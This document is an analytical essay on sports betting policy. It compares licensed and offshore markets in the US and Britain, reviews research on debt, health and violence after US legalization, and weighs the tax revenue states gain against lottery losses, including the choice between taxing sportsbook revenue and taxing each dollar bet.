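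Some bettors have moved to licensed sportsbooks and later returned to offshore ones. The Washington Post interviewed an accountant near Detroit who gladly gave up Bovada, an offshore sportsbook, when Michigan legalized online betting in 2021. He won so often that licensed sportsbooks lowered his betting limits, and eventually BetMGM would accept no more than a penny from him on a baseball game. He went back to Bovada. The big offshore books tend to welcome skilled bettors because their bets help the bookmaker set better odds.

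Evidence from other countries is no clearer. Licensed operators paid for Regulus's estimates of the black markets in South Africa and Brazil. Regulus estimates that South Africa's black market shrank from around 70% of online spending in 2014 to 7%, which it attributes to licensed operators being able to offer casino games online since 2020–21. Its report also mentions another estimate that puts the South African black market at $1.5 billion or more, against Regulus's $0.2 billion. In Brazil, which moved in 2026 to shut down all online betting, Regulus estimates that the black market has grown from about $1 billion a year to almost $4 billion. If that is right, many customers of the closed sites went on betting illegally, but the estimate doesn't show how many stopped betting, which is the purpose of a ban.

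Much better evidence could come from tracking the legal and illegal markets in each US state over time, as Newall and Jonsson suggest. States legalized at different times, which would help with comparisons, but no one has a reliable series for illegal betting. Without one, the most defensible reading is that licensing moved many existing bettors to legal apps and also created a much larger group of new bettors, some of whom also bet illegally. Going by the American Gaming Association's figures, the new bettors have added at least as much illegal betting since 2022 as the move to legal apps has removed. If so, licensing has not reduced the harm from unlicensed betting in those years.

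### How strict can a licence be? The British test

Britain has long licensed most forms of online gambling, and the debate there is about how much the government can demand of operators before customers leave licensed sites. In April 2026 the government raised the duty on online casino games from 21% to 40% of operators' revenue, and in April 2027 the duty on most online sports betting will rise from 15% to 25%. The government expected to raise more than £1 billion a year and acknowledged that some customers might move to illegal sites, according to The Redditch Standard's *The UK's Illegal Gambling Problem Is Real*.

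The duty applies to revenue before the operator deducts the cost of bonuses and free bets, so each free bet now costs a licensed firm more. H2 Gambling Capital's *H2 Analysis of UK Online Tax Increase* (2025) predicts that firms will respond mostly by cutting bonuses and marketing, and that channelisation, the licensed share of the market, will fall to 84%. In an industry-funded forecast, Regulus expects the illegal market to grow from $0.5 billion in 2025 to about $2.4 billion, or 19% of demand, by 2027. Besides the duty, it blames checks on whether customers can afford their losses and the absence of cryptocurrency payments at licensed sites.

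Estimates of offshore betting up to the tax rise differ by source. H2 estimates that offshore sites' revenue from British customers rose from about £200 million in 2019 to £685 million in 2025. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, hosts H2's report on its website. *H2 report finds offshore online market growth linked to tax hike* (Evans, 2026) describes the method. H2 starts from web traffic, corrects for people who leave a site at once, and multiplies by a "spend coefficient" because it believes that offshore sites attract bigger spenders. The result is sensitive to that coefficient. Regulus's estimate for 2025 is only a little over half as large as H2's.

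The International Federation of Horseracing Authorities reports much faster growth, based on visits to 301 betting sites, 227 of them unlicensed (Evans, 2026, *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021 says IFHA*). In late 2021 the unlicensed sites had about one visit for every 100 to the licensed sites, and in the first seven months of 2026 they had 19.4 for every 100. Racing has a financial interest here too, because licensed bookmakers in Britain pay a levy to the sport.

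Britain's Gambling Commission finds no such surge. Its data begin in May 2024 and cover around 1,000 illegal sites. Engagement rose in autumn 2024, then fell back. *Illegal gambling* (Livesley, 2026) extended the series to February 2026 and still found no sustained growth over the 21 months. The Commission had already raised its estimates by 30% to account for traffic hidden by virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Livesley warns that the hidden share may have risen after July 2025, when new online safety rules led many Britons to install VPNs.

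The start dates explain part of the disagreement, since growth before May 2024 wouldn't appear in the Commission's series. The choice of sites may explain more. If the racing federation listed the unlicensed sites that are popular today and traced their traffic back to 2021, it would find growth almost automatically, because the list would leave out sites that were popular then and have since closed. The British Horseracing Authority's *Statement on IFHA study into the growth of betting on unlicensed sites* (2025) reports that an earlier federation study, which covered only 22 unlicensed sites, found a little over 600,000 unique visits a month in 2024. The newer study found more than 25 million a month in 2025. Neither the federation nor the Commission can yet say what effect the tax rise had, because the Commission's published series ends two months before it and the growth the federation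 found began years earlier.

A count of visitors also misses how much each one spends. In November 2026 the Commission put the use of illegal sites at 1% (Halvorsen, *UKGC: 7.8 million illegal gambling URLs reported*, 2026). GCI objected that prevalence does not measure revenue (Tupikova, *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*, 2026). The objection is fair, given who the heavy users are. The Commission also examined volunteers' bank records, and 45% of those who repeatedly paid illegal sites scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling (*UKGC Study: Illegal Gambling Sits Alongside Licensed Play*, 2026).

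Many illegal sites target people who have chosen to be barred from licensed gambling. Nearly 500,000 people have registered with GamStop, a British scheme that blocks them from every licensed gambling site at their own request. Some illegal operators advertise themselves as "not on GamStop", with a logo that crosses out the scheme's own. Newall and Jonsson cite an estimate that such promotions make up 84% of all illegal gambling advertising in Britain. They conclude that restrictions on licensed firms aren't the main reason people go to illegal sites, and that tighter limits might even shrink the illegal sites' audience because fewer people would need to exclude themselves.

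The bank records make that account look incomplete. In the same group of repeat payers, 91% also used licensed operators, which someone on GamStop couldn't do online. Some may have joined the scheme partway through or bet in shops, but most were probably free to gamble legally and chose to use illegal sites as well. Another reason people go to illegal sites is that they are wary of checks on their personal data, according to Commission research summarised in *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026). A regulator could win back some of these customers by requiring fewer checks, but that would weaken protection for the people who need them.

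It can't do the same for people who have excluded themselves, because letting them into licensed sites would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Cohen (2026), in *Sports Betting Critics Should Focus Their Ire More On The Illegal Market*, writes about the United States, but his advice also fits Britain. He supports tougher rules for licensed firms and recommends that regulators pair them with enforcement against illegal sites, which would weaken the industry's claim that every new rule drives customers away. The Commission has stepped up its own enforcement, reporting 7.8 million illegal gambling web addresses and sending 1,005 cease-and-desist notices in six months.

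## Financial and health harm after US states began to license

Licensing brought in many people who had not bet on sports before, so total harm depends largely on what happened to them. Economists can study these harms more reliably than offshore betting, because banks, credit bureaus and police forces already keep records for other purposes. There is fairly good evidence that legal online betting left more people behind on their debts. How much harm each bettor suffered is much less certain, and the evidence on health is weaker still.

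### Why the start dates matter

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of legalizing betting by comparing changes in states that legalize it with changes in states that keep the ban. Comparing the states at a single point in time would prove little, because they also differ in income, age and much else. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of borrowers behind on their debts rises from 10% to 11% in states that legalize and from 12% to 12.7% in states that keep the ban. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.3 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed equally without legalization. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups were changing equally before legalization.

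States legalized betting in different quarters from 2018 onwards, so an unrelated cause would have to reach each state just after it legalized to produce the same pattern. If every state had legalized in the same quarter, anything else that happened then could look like an effect of betting.

By early 2026, the quarterly rate of diagnosed gambling disorder was 4.8 per 100,000 adult patients in states that had legalized sports betting and 2.2 in the others, according to Epic Research, which analyses medical records. But the rate rose roughly in parallel across the legalizing states, regardless of when legal betting began in each. Epic Research therefore does not attribute the rise to legalization, and suggests that the growth of prediction markets may be one cause.

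Even with staggered dates, the estimates can be wrong. States might have legalized because their economies were already in trouble, although *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) found that local economic growth did not predict when a state would start. Some older statistical methods also compare later states with early ones, which makes a later state look healthier than it is if debts in the early states are still getting worse. Goss and Mangrum avoid this by comparing only with places without legal betting. They also leave the second quarter of 2020 out of their averages, because the pandemic had stopped most American sport.

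The main difficulty is again that people cross state lines to bet. Their missed payments count as debts in the states with a ban, so the estimated harm is too low. Baker and colleagues drop counties that border a legal state. Goss and Mangrum exclude every county within 60 miles of such a state from the comparison group, and estimate the effect on the closest counties separately. The correction changed their result for overdue debt only from 0.30 to 0.31 percentage points.

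### Savings, credit cards and overdrafts

Baker and colleagues used bank and card transactions from 230,171 households to study all 26 launches of online betting between August 2018 and September 2023. After a launch, the average household deposited about $25 more per quarter with sportsbooks. Households that ever bet deposited $180 per quarter on average, and about two-thirds of them deposited again, usually in growing amounts.

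The money people bet came mostly out of savings. Households' net deposits into brokerage accounts fell by about 14% compared with those in states without online betting, while spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall. Spending on restaurants, cable television and other entertainment rose, presumably because people like to watch the games they bet on.

Men do about three-quarters of sports betting, so the researchers compared households by the predicted gender of the account holder to estimate how much saving each dollar of betting replaced. They found that each dollar deposited with a sportsbook reduced net investment by just under a dollar. This estimate is valid only if men's investing would otherwise have changed in the same way as women's, which is a strong assumption. The data also cover only after-tax investments, so they would not include any change in workplace pension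 contributions.

Households with little financial slack did worst. Their credit card balances rose by about $368 relative to those of better-off households, or 8% of the average balance. They also paid off less of their card debt and overdrew their bank accounts more often. Households without savings have to borrow to pay for a betting habit, while those with savings can invest less instead.

### Credit scores and bankruptcies

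Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio used credit reports for about 7 million Americans. In the latest version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, they find that legal betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points, while adding online betting in states that already had in-person betting lowered it by about 12 points. Bankruptcy filings, debts sent to collectors, and late payments on cards and car loans rose.

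In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated increase in bankruptcies was about 25%, or one more bankruptcy for every 10,000 consumers. Late payments on cards and car loans also rose by about a quarter, according to Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*. Daily Citizen belongs to Focus on the Family, a Christian group that campaigns against gambling, but these figures come from the paper. The damage was worst among people who already had credit scores below 600.

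The contrast between online and in-person betting is plausible, because opening an app is much easier than driving to a casino. The 12-point fall is harder to accept. Goss and Mangrum, using a different set of credit reports, find that the median score fell by only about one point, and only after two years or more. The median can miss harm among people with low scores, so the two results need not match. But if only 3% of the population took up betting, as Goss and Mangrum estimate, an average fall of 12 points would mean that new bettors lost almost 400 points on average, on a scale of 350 to 850 in their data. Even if 14% of people bet, they would have lost about 86 points on average. Something else was probably lowering scores in the states that added online betting. By the end of the study period, only eight states had in-person betting alone, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which leaves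 few close comparisons for the states that also allowed online betting.

Goss and Mangrum find no rise in bankruptcies, but this does not contradict a rise of one per 10,000 people, which is far too small for them to detect. They count everyone with a bankruptcy on their credit report, about 3% of people, and their estimate has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, while one more bankruptcy per 10,000 people is a rise of 0.01 points.

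### Overdue debts

Goss and Mangrum's most important result is that legal online betting raised delinquency, defined as being at least 90 days late on any debt, by 0.31 percentage points from a starting rate of 10.71%. They used a 5% sample of American credit reports, grouped into 3,127 counties. The 0.31-point figure is an average that excludes the first year, because debts take time to become delinquent. By the third year the increase had passed half a percentage point and was still growing.

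Delinquency rose most among people under 40. Their credit card delinquency rate rose by 1.02 percentage points from 12.85%, and their car loan delinquency rate rose by 0.55 points from 9.80%, though the car loan increase is only marginally significant. Car loan delinquency also rose among people aged 40 to 64. Delinquency did not clearly change among those over 65, and mortgage delinquency did not rise at any age. In surveys, most sports bettors are young men, so this pattern is roughly what one would expect if betting was the cause. A general downturn would probably have hurt older borrowers too.

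Student loan delinquency rose by more than a percentage point, but this figure is unreliable. The federal government suspended repayments during the pandemic, and late payments only began to reappear on credit reports in early 2025.

### How much harm to each new bettor?

The credit reports don't include who bets, so the 0.31 points is an average over everyone, including the great majority who never opened a betting app. Goss and Mangrum estimate the effect on people who took up betting by dividing this average by their share, 3.1%.

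For every 1,000 adults, legalization creates about 31 new bettors and about three more people who are seriously late on a debt. If betting caused all three cases, and all three people are among the 31, then betting raised the share of new bettors who are seriously late on a debt by about 10 percentage points, which would roughly double the usual rate of 10.7%.

The delinquency estimate could reasonably lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the effect per bettor could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The effect per bettor also depends heavily on how many people are counted as bettors. The 3.1% counts people who deposit money in a given quarter, but someone who bet last winter and stopped in the spring may still be in debt in the autumn. Surveys that Goss and Mangrum cite find that 10% to 15% of adults bet online in a year. In Baker and colleagues' data, averages of $25 for all households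 and $180 for betting households imply that about 14% of households bet at some point. Dividing 0.31 points by 14% gives only about 2 points per bettor, though some of those households may have been betting before legalization.

*Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds* reports an estimate that legalization reduced food sufficiency by 2.1%. Researchers converted this to a 10.5% reduction among active bettors by assuming that one in five adults bets. Using Goss and Mangrum's 3.1% instead of one in five would give a 68% reduction.

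A better test of the 10-point figure comes from counties where betting was still illegal but a legal state was less than 15 miles away. If betting causes delinquency, and each new bettor is equally likely to fall behind, these counties should show a small rise in delinquency to match their small rise in betting, but they don't. The table uses Goss and Mangrum's estimates, and its last two rows divide the increases by the number of new bettors.

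| | Legal states | Nearby counties without legal betting |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of people betting | 3.09 points | 0.44 points |
| Rise in deposits per person per quarter | $45.95 | $6.68 |
| Rise in delinquency rate | 0.31 points | 0.18 points |
| Extra deposits per new bettor per quarter | about $1,490 | about $1,520 |
| Extra delinquency per new bettor | 10 points | 41 points |

Nearby counties had about 15% of the increase in betting but 58% of the increase in delinquency. Taken literally, these estimates mean that betting caused four in ten of the new bettors there to fall seriously behind on a debt. Those bettors did not deposit noticeably more than new bettors in legal states, so heavier betting can't explain the difference.

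It could partly be chance. The 0.18 has a standard error of 0.14 and is not statistically different from zero. If the true effect were 10 points per bettor, delinquency in nearby counties would have risen by about 0.04 points, which the data can't rule out. But chance is a poor explanation for the results among people under 40. Their credit card delinquency rose by 1.25 points in nearby counties, compared with 1.02 points in the legal states, and their car-loan delinquency also rose more in nearby counties. Both increases are statistically significant.

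Goss and Mangrum suggest that states with legal betting spend some of their betting taxes on helplines, support groups and education, which people in nearby states may not have. These services would have to be very effective to prevent three-quarters of the harm, and few people use them. In Florida, a state of 23 million people, about 1,400 people a year called the helpline about online gambling after legalization, according to Reason Foundation's *Florida's surge in gambling helpline calls isn't what it seems*.

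More likely, one of the assumptions behind the division is wrong. Goss and Mangrum acknowledge that it assumes legalization leads to unpaid debt only through betting with sportsbooks, and that new bettors were not heading for financial trouble anyway. The first assumption would fail if sportsbook advertising reached people across the border and some of them bet with offshore sites instead. Goss and Mangrum counted deposits only at a list of major American sportsbooks, so they would miss that betting but still see the debts. The estimates would also be wrong if young people near legal states were falling behind on debts for some other reason, such as local job losses or higher rents.

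If some other cause affected both places equally, subtracting the nearby counties' figures from the legal states' removes it. That leaves 0.13 points of extra delinquency for 2.65% more people betting, or about 5 points per new bettor. About half of the 0.31 would then have nothing to do with betting. This is a rough calculation from two imprecise numbers, and it breaks down for credit cards among people under 40, where it implies that betting reduces delinquency. Still, it is a reason to treat 10 points as nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. The evidence that legalization increased overdue debt at all is much stronger.

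### Helpline calls and suicides

Brad Greenwood, Gorkem Turgut Ozer and Anand Gopal compared suicides and calls to the National Problem Gambling Hotline before and after states legalized sports betting. They report in *Let it Ride!* (Information Systems Research) that both increased where states legalized online betting, especially among young, unmarried and less educated men. Calls rose by 22.8%, and legalizing physical sportsbooks made no significant difference, according to George Mason University's *Is legalized sports betting a safe bet?* (2026).

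Helpline calls are an imperfect measure of addiction. Sportsbook advertisements usually carry a helpline number, so calls may rise because more people know whom to call. The totals are also small. Florida's helpline had about 588 callers a year about online gambling before legal sports betting launched. The later figure of 1,400 is more than double that, but Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, notes that it is only about six people in every 100,000. Most people with a gambling problem probably never call a helpline, though.

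Web searches have the same weakness. In Pennsylvania, searches about gambling addiction were 33% higher than expected after physical sportsbooks opened and 61% higher after online ones launched, according to CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds*. The president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, replied that the study measured awareness of problem gambling, not how common it is.

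The claim that online betting has raised suicide rates remains disputed and unproven. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2025), in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*, find no increase in suicides after legalization. They compared each legalizing state with a weighted mix of states without legal betting, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same path beforehand. But they found that helpline calls rose across the 14 states they analysed, most of all in New York, and they warn that the federal suicide data have limitations, according to Christine Clark of the University of California, San Diego. Suicide is rare, and new bettors are a small part of any state's population, so even a large increase in risk among them could be hard to detect.

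### Drinking and violence

Dasgupta and Ghimire (2026), in *Gambling and Substance Use*, used a large national health survey from 2016 to 2023. After online betting became legal, men aged 35 and under who already binge drank (five or more drinks on one occasion) did so on 0.46 more days a month, an increase of about 10%. They detected no increase in the number of young men who binge, and found no effect on smoking, on young women or on adults as a whole.

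The drinking result could be due to chance. The researchers report 60 estimates from their preferred method, covering the three main groups and ten measures of smoking and drinking, and this is the only statistically significant one. But young men are the group one would have expected in advance to be affected, the increase began only after legalization, and it had not faded five years later. Other evidence on young men's mental health is mixed. Dasgupta and Ghimire cite a 2024 study in which legalization made poor mental health less common among men aged 18 to 24 and more common among men aged 30 to 34, which is hard to explain.

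The research on violence uses a cleverer design, because the result of a single football game is close to random after accounting for the betting odds. An earlier study had found that men's violence against their partners rises after upset losses by the local National Football League team. *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence* (Arnesen and Matsuzawa, 2025) uses police reports from 2011 to 2022 to test whether it rises further where betting is legal, looking at Sundays when the local team lost a game it was favoured to win by four points or more.

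They find that reports of violence rise more after an upset in states with legal betting. They put the extra increase at 10 percentage points in the abstract and 4 to 6 in the text. The figures seem to differ because the 10 points leave out a small fall in reported violence on other Sundays in those states. Once that fall is subtracted, reports in those states are 8.5% to 9.6% higher after an upset than on a Sunday without a home-team game.

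The details are consistent with gambling losses causing the increase. It came from states with mobile betting, not those with only in-person betting, and it was larger just after paydays. It was also larger when the team had been winning, when fans may be most confident about betting on it, though that comparison is imprecise. There was no increase on Sunday mornings before the games. The number of incidents is small, since a team suffers about one such upset a season and the increase amounts to about two more reports that day in an area of 5 million people. Arnesen and Matsuzawa have good evidence that gambling losses can lead to violence, but they did not measure how much violence legalization has caused overall. Rice University's *Legal sports betting linked to sharp increases in violent crime, study finds* reports that another study found more crime around professional games after legalization,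 including after games that went to overtime.

### Can risk per bettor stay the same while harm rises?

*Beyond Sports Betting Legalization* (2025) found no sign that legalization makes gambling problems worse. In March and April 2022, Xu, Grubbs and Kraus surveyed 974 sports bettors in states with legal betting and 307 in states without it, and scored each on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, living in a state with legal betting did not predict a higher score. Younger and less educated bettors had higher scores in both kinds of state. Reason Foundation cites a 2025 study that followed bettors over time and also found no significant difference.

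Xu and colleagues surveyed only people who already bet, so they could not detect an increase in the number of bettors. If 10 in every 100 bettors have a serious problem whether or not betting is legal, and legalization raises the number of bettors from 100 to 300, the number with a problem rises from 10 to 30 while the average score among bettors stays the same. The deposit data roughly fit this pattern. Goss and Mangrum report in *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that deposits per bettor have levelled off since 2022, while deposits per adult keep growing because more people are betting.

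Equal average severity could even hide some worsening. Betting where it is illegal takes some effort, so people who do it may be keener gamblers than the casual bettors whom legal apps attract. If legal states have many more casual bettors but the same average severity, their other bettors may be doing worse than before. The survey was also early, since overdue debts take a year or more to rise.

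State surveys since then suggest that risk per bettor may have risen too. In Maryland, disordered gambling rose from 4% of residents in 2022 to 5.7% in 2024, after mobile betting became legal, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Disordering Gambling Rises in Maryland After Mobile Sports Betting Legalization*. Over the same period, the share of residents betting on sports rose from 14% to 17%, and the share betting online rose from 3% to 12%, News From The States reported. An increase of about a fifth in sports bettors can't by itself explain a 42% increase in disordered gambling. Existing bettors may have developed more gambling problems once they could bet by phone.

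In Massachusetts, the rate of problem gambling among regular gamblers rose from 12% in 2014 to 25% in 2023, according to NHPR's *'Going in the wrong direction'* (2024). Casinos also opened in the state during those years, and neither state's survey had a comparison group, so these figures are weaker evidence about cause than the credit studies.

### What the studies leave out

None of these studies measures the harm that offshore sites and local bookmakers did under the old ban. Americans would still have gambled without legal betting. Before 2018, 75% to 80% of them gambled in some way each year, according to *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of an online textbook. Some of the people who took up a licensed app must already have been losing money elsewhere.

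This gap matters less for overdue debt than it might seem. The estimates compare everyone's debts before and after legalization, so they already include any improvement among people who left offshore sites for legal ones and became better at paying their bills. Delinquency still rose overall. But credit reports don't show some of the harms that licensing was supposed to reduce, such as money owed to a bookmaker, threats from the person collecting it, and winnings that an offshore site refuses to pay. No one has measured whether licensing has made these less common.

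No one estimates how much people enjoy betting, either. Even if one in ten new bettors fell behind on a debt because of betting, the rest did not, and many of them presumably thought the fun was worth the money. Spending, which economists often use as a rough guide to how much people value something, is a bad guide here because some bettors spend more than they mean to, and those who spend the most may be the ones who most want to stop.

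## Tax revenue from licensed sports betting

States have licensed sports betting largely to raise revenue. *The expansion of gambling across the Americas poses risks to mental health*, a 2024 review of gambling laws in 38 states and the District of Columbia, found that 23 of the 39 jurisdictions gave revenue or economic growth as a reason for the change, and only four mentioned public health. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, presented sports betting as a way to raise money "without raising taxes on working families". The revenue is small next to state budgets, and some of it may replace state lottery revenue.

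### How much the states collect

States collected $3.3 billion in sports betting taxes in 2025, according to a Census Bureau figure cited in *A Bad Bet* (Lehman, 2026), a Manhattan Institute paper that argues for tighter rules. That was about 0.2% of the $1.5 trillion that states raised from all taxes. Tobacco taxes brought in $14.8 billion and alcohol taxes $8.3 billion. New Hampshire was the only state where sports betting supplied more than 1% of state taxes.

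Nearly every state taxes sportsbooks' revenue, at rates from 6.75% in Nevada and Iowa to 51% in New York, New Hampshire, Oregon and Rhode Island. New York's sportsbooks won about $2.28 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Expanded Sports Betting Legalization Would Generate Billions in Tax Revenue*, a paper from the Tax Foundation think tank (Hoffer and Macumber-Rosin, 2026). At 51%, that yields about $1.16 billion in tax, more than a third of what all the states collected that year.

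Hoffer and Macumber-Rosin's figures give little support to their warning that very high tax rates push bettors towards illegal sites. Sportsbooks in New York, where the rate is very high, won $316 per resident aged 18 to 44, against an average of $233 across the legal states and $152 in Michigan, where the rate is about 8%. The number of competing sportsbooks seems to matter more. Washington, D.C., gave one company a monopoly on its betting app, then opened the market in 2024, and sportsbook revenue per resident in that age group rose from $83 to $240. A government that wants more tax revenue therefore has a reason to let more companies compete for bettors, even if that increases harm.

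These sums exclude prediction markets, whose operators claim exemption from state betting taxes. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Begin Testing Taxes on Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the first attempts to tax them.

### Does sports betting take money from the lottery?

State lotteries raised $29.7 billion in fiscal 2024 after prizes and running costs, more than ten times what sports betting raised. A 10% drop in those lottery proceeds would cancel out the entire gain from sports betting.

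Coombs, Madonia and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling with State Budgets*, estimate a loss of about that size. They used difference-in-differences to compare 42 states from 2012 to 2023 and found that net lottery revenue fell by 10% to 13% after legal betting began. Before legalization, lottery revenue had moved in parallel in the states that legalized betting and the comparison states. The researchers estimate that lottery revenue and betting tax combined fell by 5% to 8%. That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero or a small gain, but probably not a gain of more than 3.4%.

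The state can lose revenue overall when people switch from the lottery to sports betting, because it keeps much more of a lottery player's money. Of every $100 people spend on lottery tickets, about $65 goes back in prizes and about $30 goes to the state. Of every $100 they bet on sports, over $91 goes back to bettors and the state collects $1.59 on average. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because bettors often stake their winnings again, so a $100 deposit can produce several hundred dollars in bets. Comparing losses is fairer. The state gets about 87 cents of each dollar lost on the lottery and about 18 cents of each dollar lost to a sportsbook, so it loses nearly 70 cents when a dollar of losses moves from the lottery to a sportsbook.

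Studies disagree about whether sports betting takes money from lotteries. Nedved, Nason and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Betting, Lotteries, and State Revenues in the Post-PASPA Era*, used monthly sales from 18 states and found no significant effect on lotteries. Baker and colleagues found no fall in lottery spending in their household bank records either, though such records would miss tickets bought with cash.

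How long betting has been legal may explain much of the disagreement. Coombs and colleagues also find little substitution in the first years, and combined revenue stays roughly flat for three years before it starts to drop. Goss and Mangrum find that legalization raised deposits by about $20 per person in the first quarter, growing to about $40 after three years. A study that covers mostly new markets could therefore miss a later loss. But few states had licensed betting for long by 2023, so the estimate for the fourth year after legalization rests on seven states and the one for the fifth year on New Jersey alone. This makes the long-run loss less certain than the average.

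A team led by Poet Larsen found that lottery sales fell by roughly 5% in the first 16 months of online betting, according to UW Foster School of Business' *Online Sports Gambling Isn’t the Tax Windfall States Expected*. Lehman, who describes an earlier version of that study, notes that New Jersey and Pennsylvania account for most of the lost revenue and that most of the other states roughly broke even. Those two states also license online casinos, which may have drawn people away from the lottery too.

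The most dramatic estimate comes from West Virginia. *Legalized Sports Betting, VLT Gambling, and State Gambling Revenues* (Humphreys, 2020) found that sports betting brought in $2.6 million in new tax but cut the tax from video lottery terminals, a type of casino gambling machine, by $45.4 million. Players switching from the machines to sports betting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. No state taxes sportsbooks at less than 6.75%, so West Virginia's can't have won more than about $39 million, while players must have lost at least $45.4 million less on the machines.

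Tennessee's lottery pays for college scholarships. Lehman reports that the state gets roughly $100 million from sports betting and has an $80 million deficit in its scholarship fund. In November 2026, Davis reported in *Tennessee Lottery revenue decline threatens college and trade school scholarships for students* that the shortfall was putting awards at risk. One state's figures can't show that betting caused the shortfall.

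### How much betting it takes to break even

Suppose a state earns $600 million a year from its lottery. If legal betting cuts that by 10% to 13%, the state loses $60 million to $78 million a year. Sportsbooks keep about 9.5 cents of each dollar bet, so a 10% tax on their revenue gives the state just under one cent per dollar bet. To make up $60 million, the state needs about $6.3 billion in bets a year.

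| Tax on sportsbook revenue | State's share of $100 in bets | Bets needed to replace $60 million | Bets needed to replace $78 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.95 | $6.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 20% | $1.90 | $3.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 51% | $4.85 | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

Colorado taxes sportsbooks at 10%, and they took more than $6.5 billion in bets in 2025. A state with that much betting would only just replace the smaller loss at Colorado's tax rate, but at New York's rate it would gain far more than it lost. That matches a study of New York that Lehman cites, which estimated that the lottery lost $151.4 million a year and the new betting tax raised $626.9 million.

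The example simplifies in two ways. The lottery's loss presumably depends on how much people bet, so a state with little betting would lose less than 10%. Some states let sportsbooks deduct free bets before calculating their tax, which lowers the state's share.

Tax revenue figures also leave out any public spending that gambling causes. For Ohio, which collected $209 million from sports betting last year, Lehman estimates extra costs of up to $182 million for health care and child-protection cases. Much of that estimate depends on the assumptions that legalization made another half a percent of residents problem gamblers, and that all of those on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, get treatment. Few people with gambling problems seek help, and the federal government pays a large part of Medicaid's costs, so the actual cost to Ohio is probably well below $182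 million.

### A tax on revenue or a tax on each dollar bet

Besides setting the tax rate, a state chooses whether to tax a sportsbook's revenue, as most do, or every dollar that people bet. Brown and Ohl show that these two taxes have very different effects.

Taking one more online bet costs a sportsbook almost nothing, so it sets its odds to win as much money as it can. A 20% tax on those winnings doesn't affect which odds earn the sportsbook the most, so it has no reason to change them. The tax can make advertising unprofitable, though, because the sportsbook pays the full cost of an advertisement but keeps only part of the revenue. Without the tax, an advertisement that costs $9 and brings in $10 makes a $1 profit. With the tax, the sportsbook keeps $8 and loses $1, so it doesn't run the advertisement.

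The evidence fits this reasoning fairly well. Sportsbooks offer the same odds in every state. When New York opened in January 2022, the average tax rate on bets at FanDuel and DraftKings jumped from 15% to 23.6%, and neither company raised its prices enough to restore its margin. Brown and Ohl also find that sportsbooks spend 19% less on local television advertising where the tax rate is 10 percentage points higher. This finding compares different states rather than the same state before and after a tax change, and it is not statistically significant when they control for income and voting patterns. But BetMGM told investors in 2022 that it had moved marketing money out of New York because of the tax.

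A tax of 2.8 cents on each dollar bet would raise about as much as a 21% tax on sportsbook revenue. Under the tax on bets, a sportsbook would lose money on any bet that earned it less than 2.8 cents per dollar, so it would do better to charge more and take fewer bets. Brown and Ohl calculate that raising one more dollar through this tax would reduce betting by $22.90, compared with $2.80 for a tax on revenue.

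They conclude that the revenue tax is better than the per-dollar tax, even for a harmful product. After counting the losses to bettors and sportsbooks and the harm avoided, they put the net cost to society of raising one more dollar at 17 cents for the revenue tax and $1.65 for the per-dollar tax. They value the harm of betting at about 5 cents per dollar bet, while sportsbooks already charge about 9.5 cents. By these estimates, the price is already too high, and a tax that raises it further prevents many bets that people would have enjoyed.

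The result assumes that running costs are close to zero. DraftKings' accounts suggest they are at most 20% of revenue, and the revenue tax still comes out ahead at that level. At 62%, roughly the average for American companies, the per-dollar tax would be slightly better. The 5 cents covers only bettors' own mistakes, such as underestimating what they will lose, and leaves out harm to their families. Doubling it narrows the gap, but the revenue tax still comes out ahead. Brown and Ohl value a dollar of sportsbook profit the same as a dollar kept by a bettor, but a legislature that cares mainly about reducing harm could reasonably choose the tax that cuts betting more.

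Illinois has tried something close to a per-dollar tax. Since July 2025, on top of its tax on revenue, it has charged each sportsbook 25 cents for each of its first 20 million online bets in a fiscal year and 50 cents for each bet after that. FanDuel, Caesars and Fanatics passed the full fee on to customers, DraftKings and bet365 added it to smaller bets, and BetMGM and BetRivers raised their minimum stakes. The fee raised $94.5 million in nine months. Because the fee doesn't rise with the stake, 50 cents is 10% of a $5 bet but only 0.5% of a $100 bet, so it does little to discourage the people who bet the most per game. The state's gambling receipts have kept growing, which Dougherty (2026), in *Illinois tax revenue from gambling increased 19% last year*, attributes mainly to sports betting and video gambling.

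Tennessee doesn't fit the theory. It collects 1.85 cents in tax on each dollar bet, yet no sportsbook there charges a fee or offers worse odds. Brown and Ohl suggest that companies might struggle to justify raising prices, because the tax replaced a heavier one.

### Pressure from neighbouring states

A state that bans betting still bears some of the debts from cross-border betting, while its neighbour collects the tax. Goss and Mangrum simulated how much tax each of 20 states without legal mobile betting in early 2025 would gain by legalizing it, and how many more borrowers would fall behind on credit cards and car loans.

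Goss and Mangrum found the strongest case for legalizing sports betting in Missouri, because its residents were already spending an estimated $348 million a year with sportsbooks, largely across the state border. They estimate that legalizing would bring Missouri about $43,000 in tax for each additional overdue account, compared with about $10,900 for California, where few people live near a state with legal betting. Missouri's voters approved sports betting in November 2024 by fewer than 3,000 votes out of nearly 3 million.

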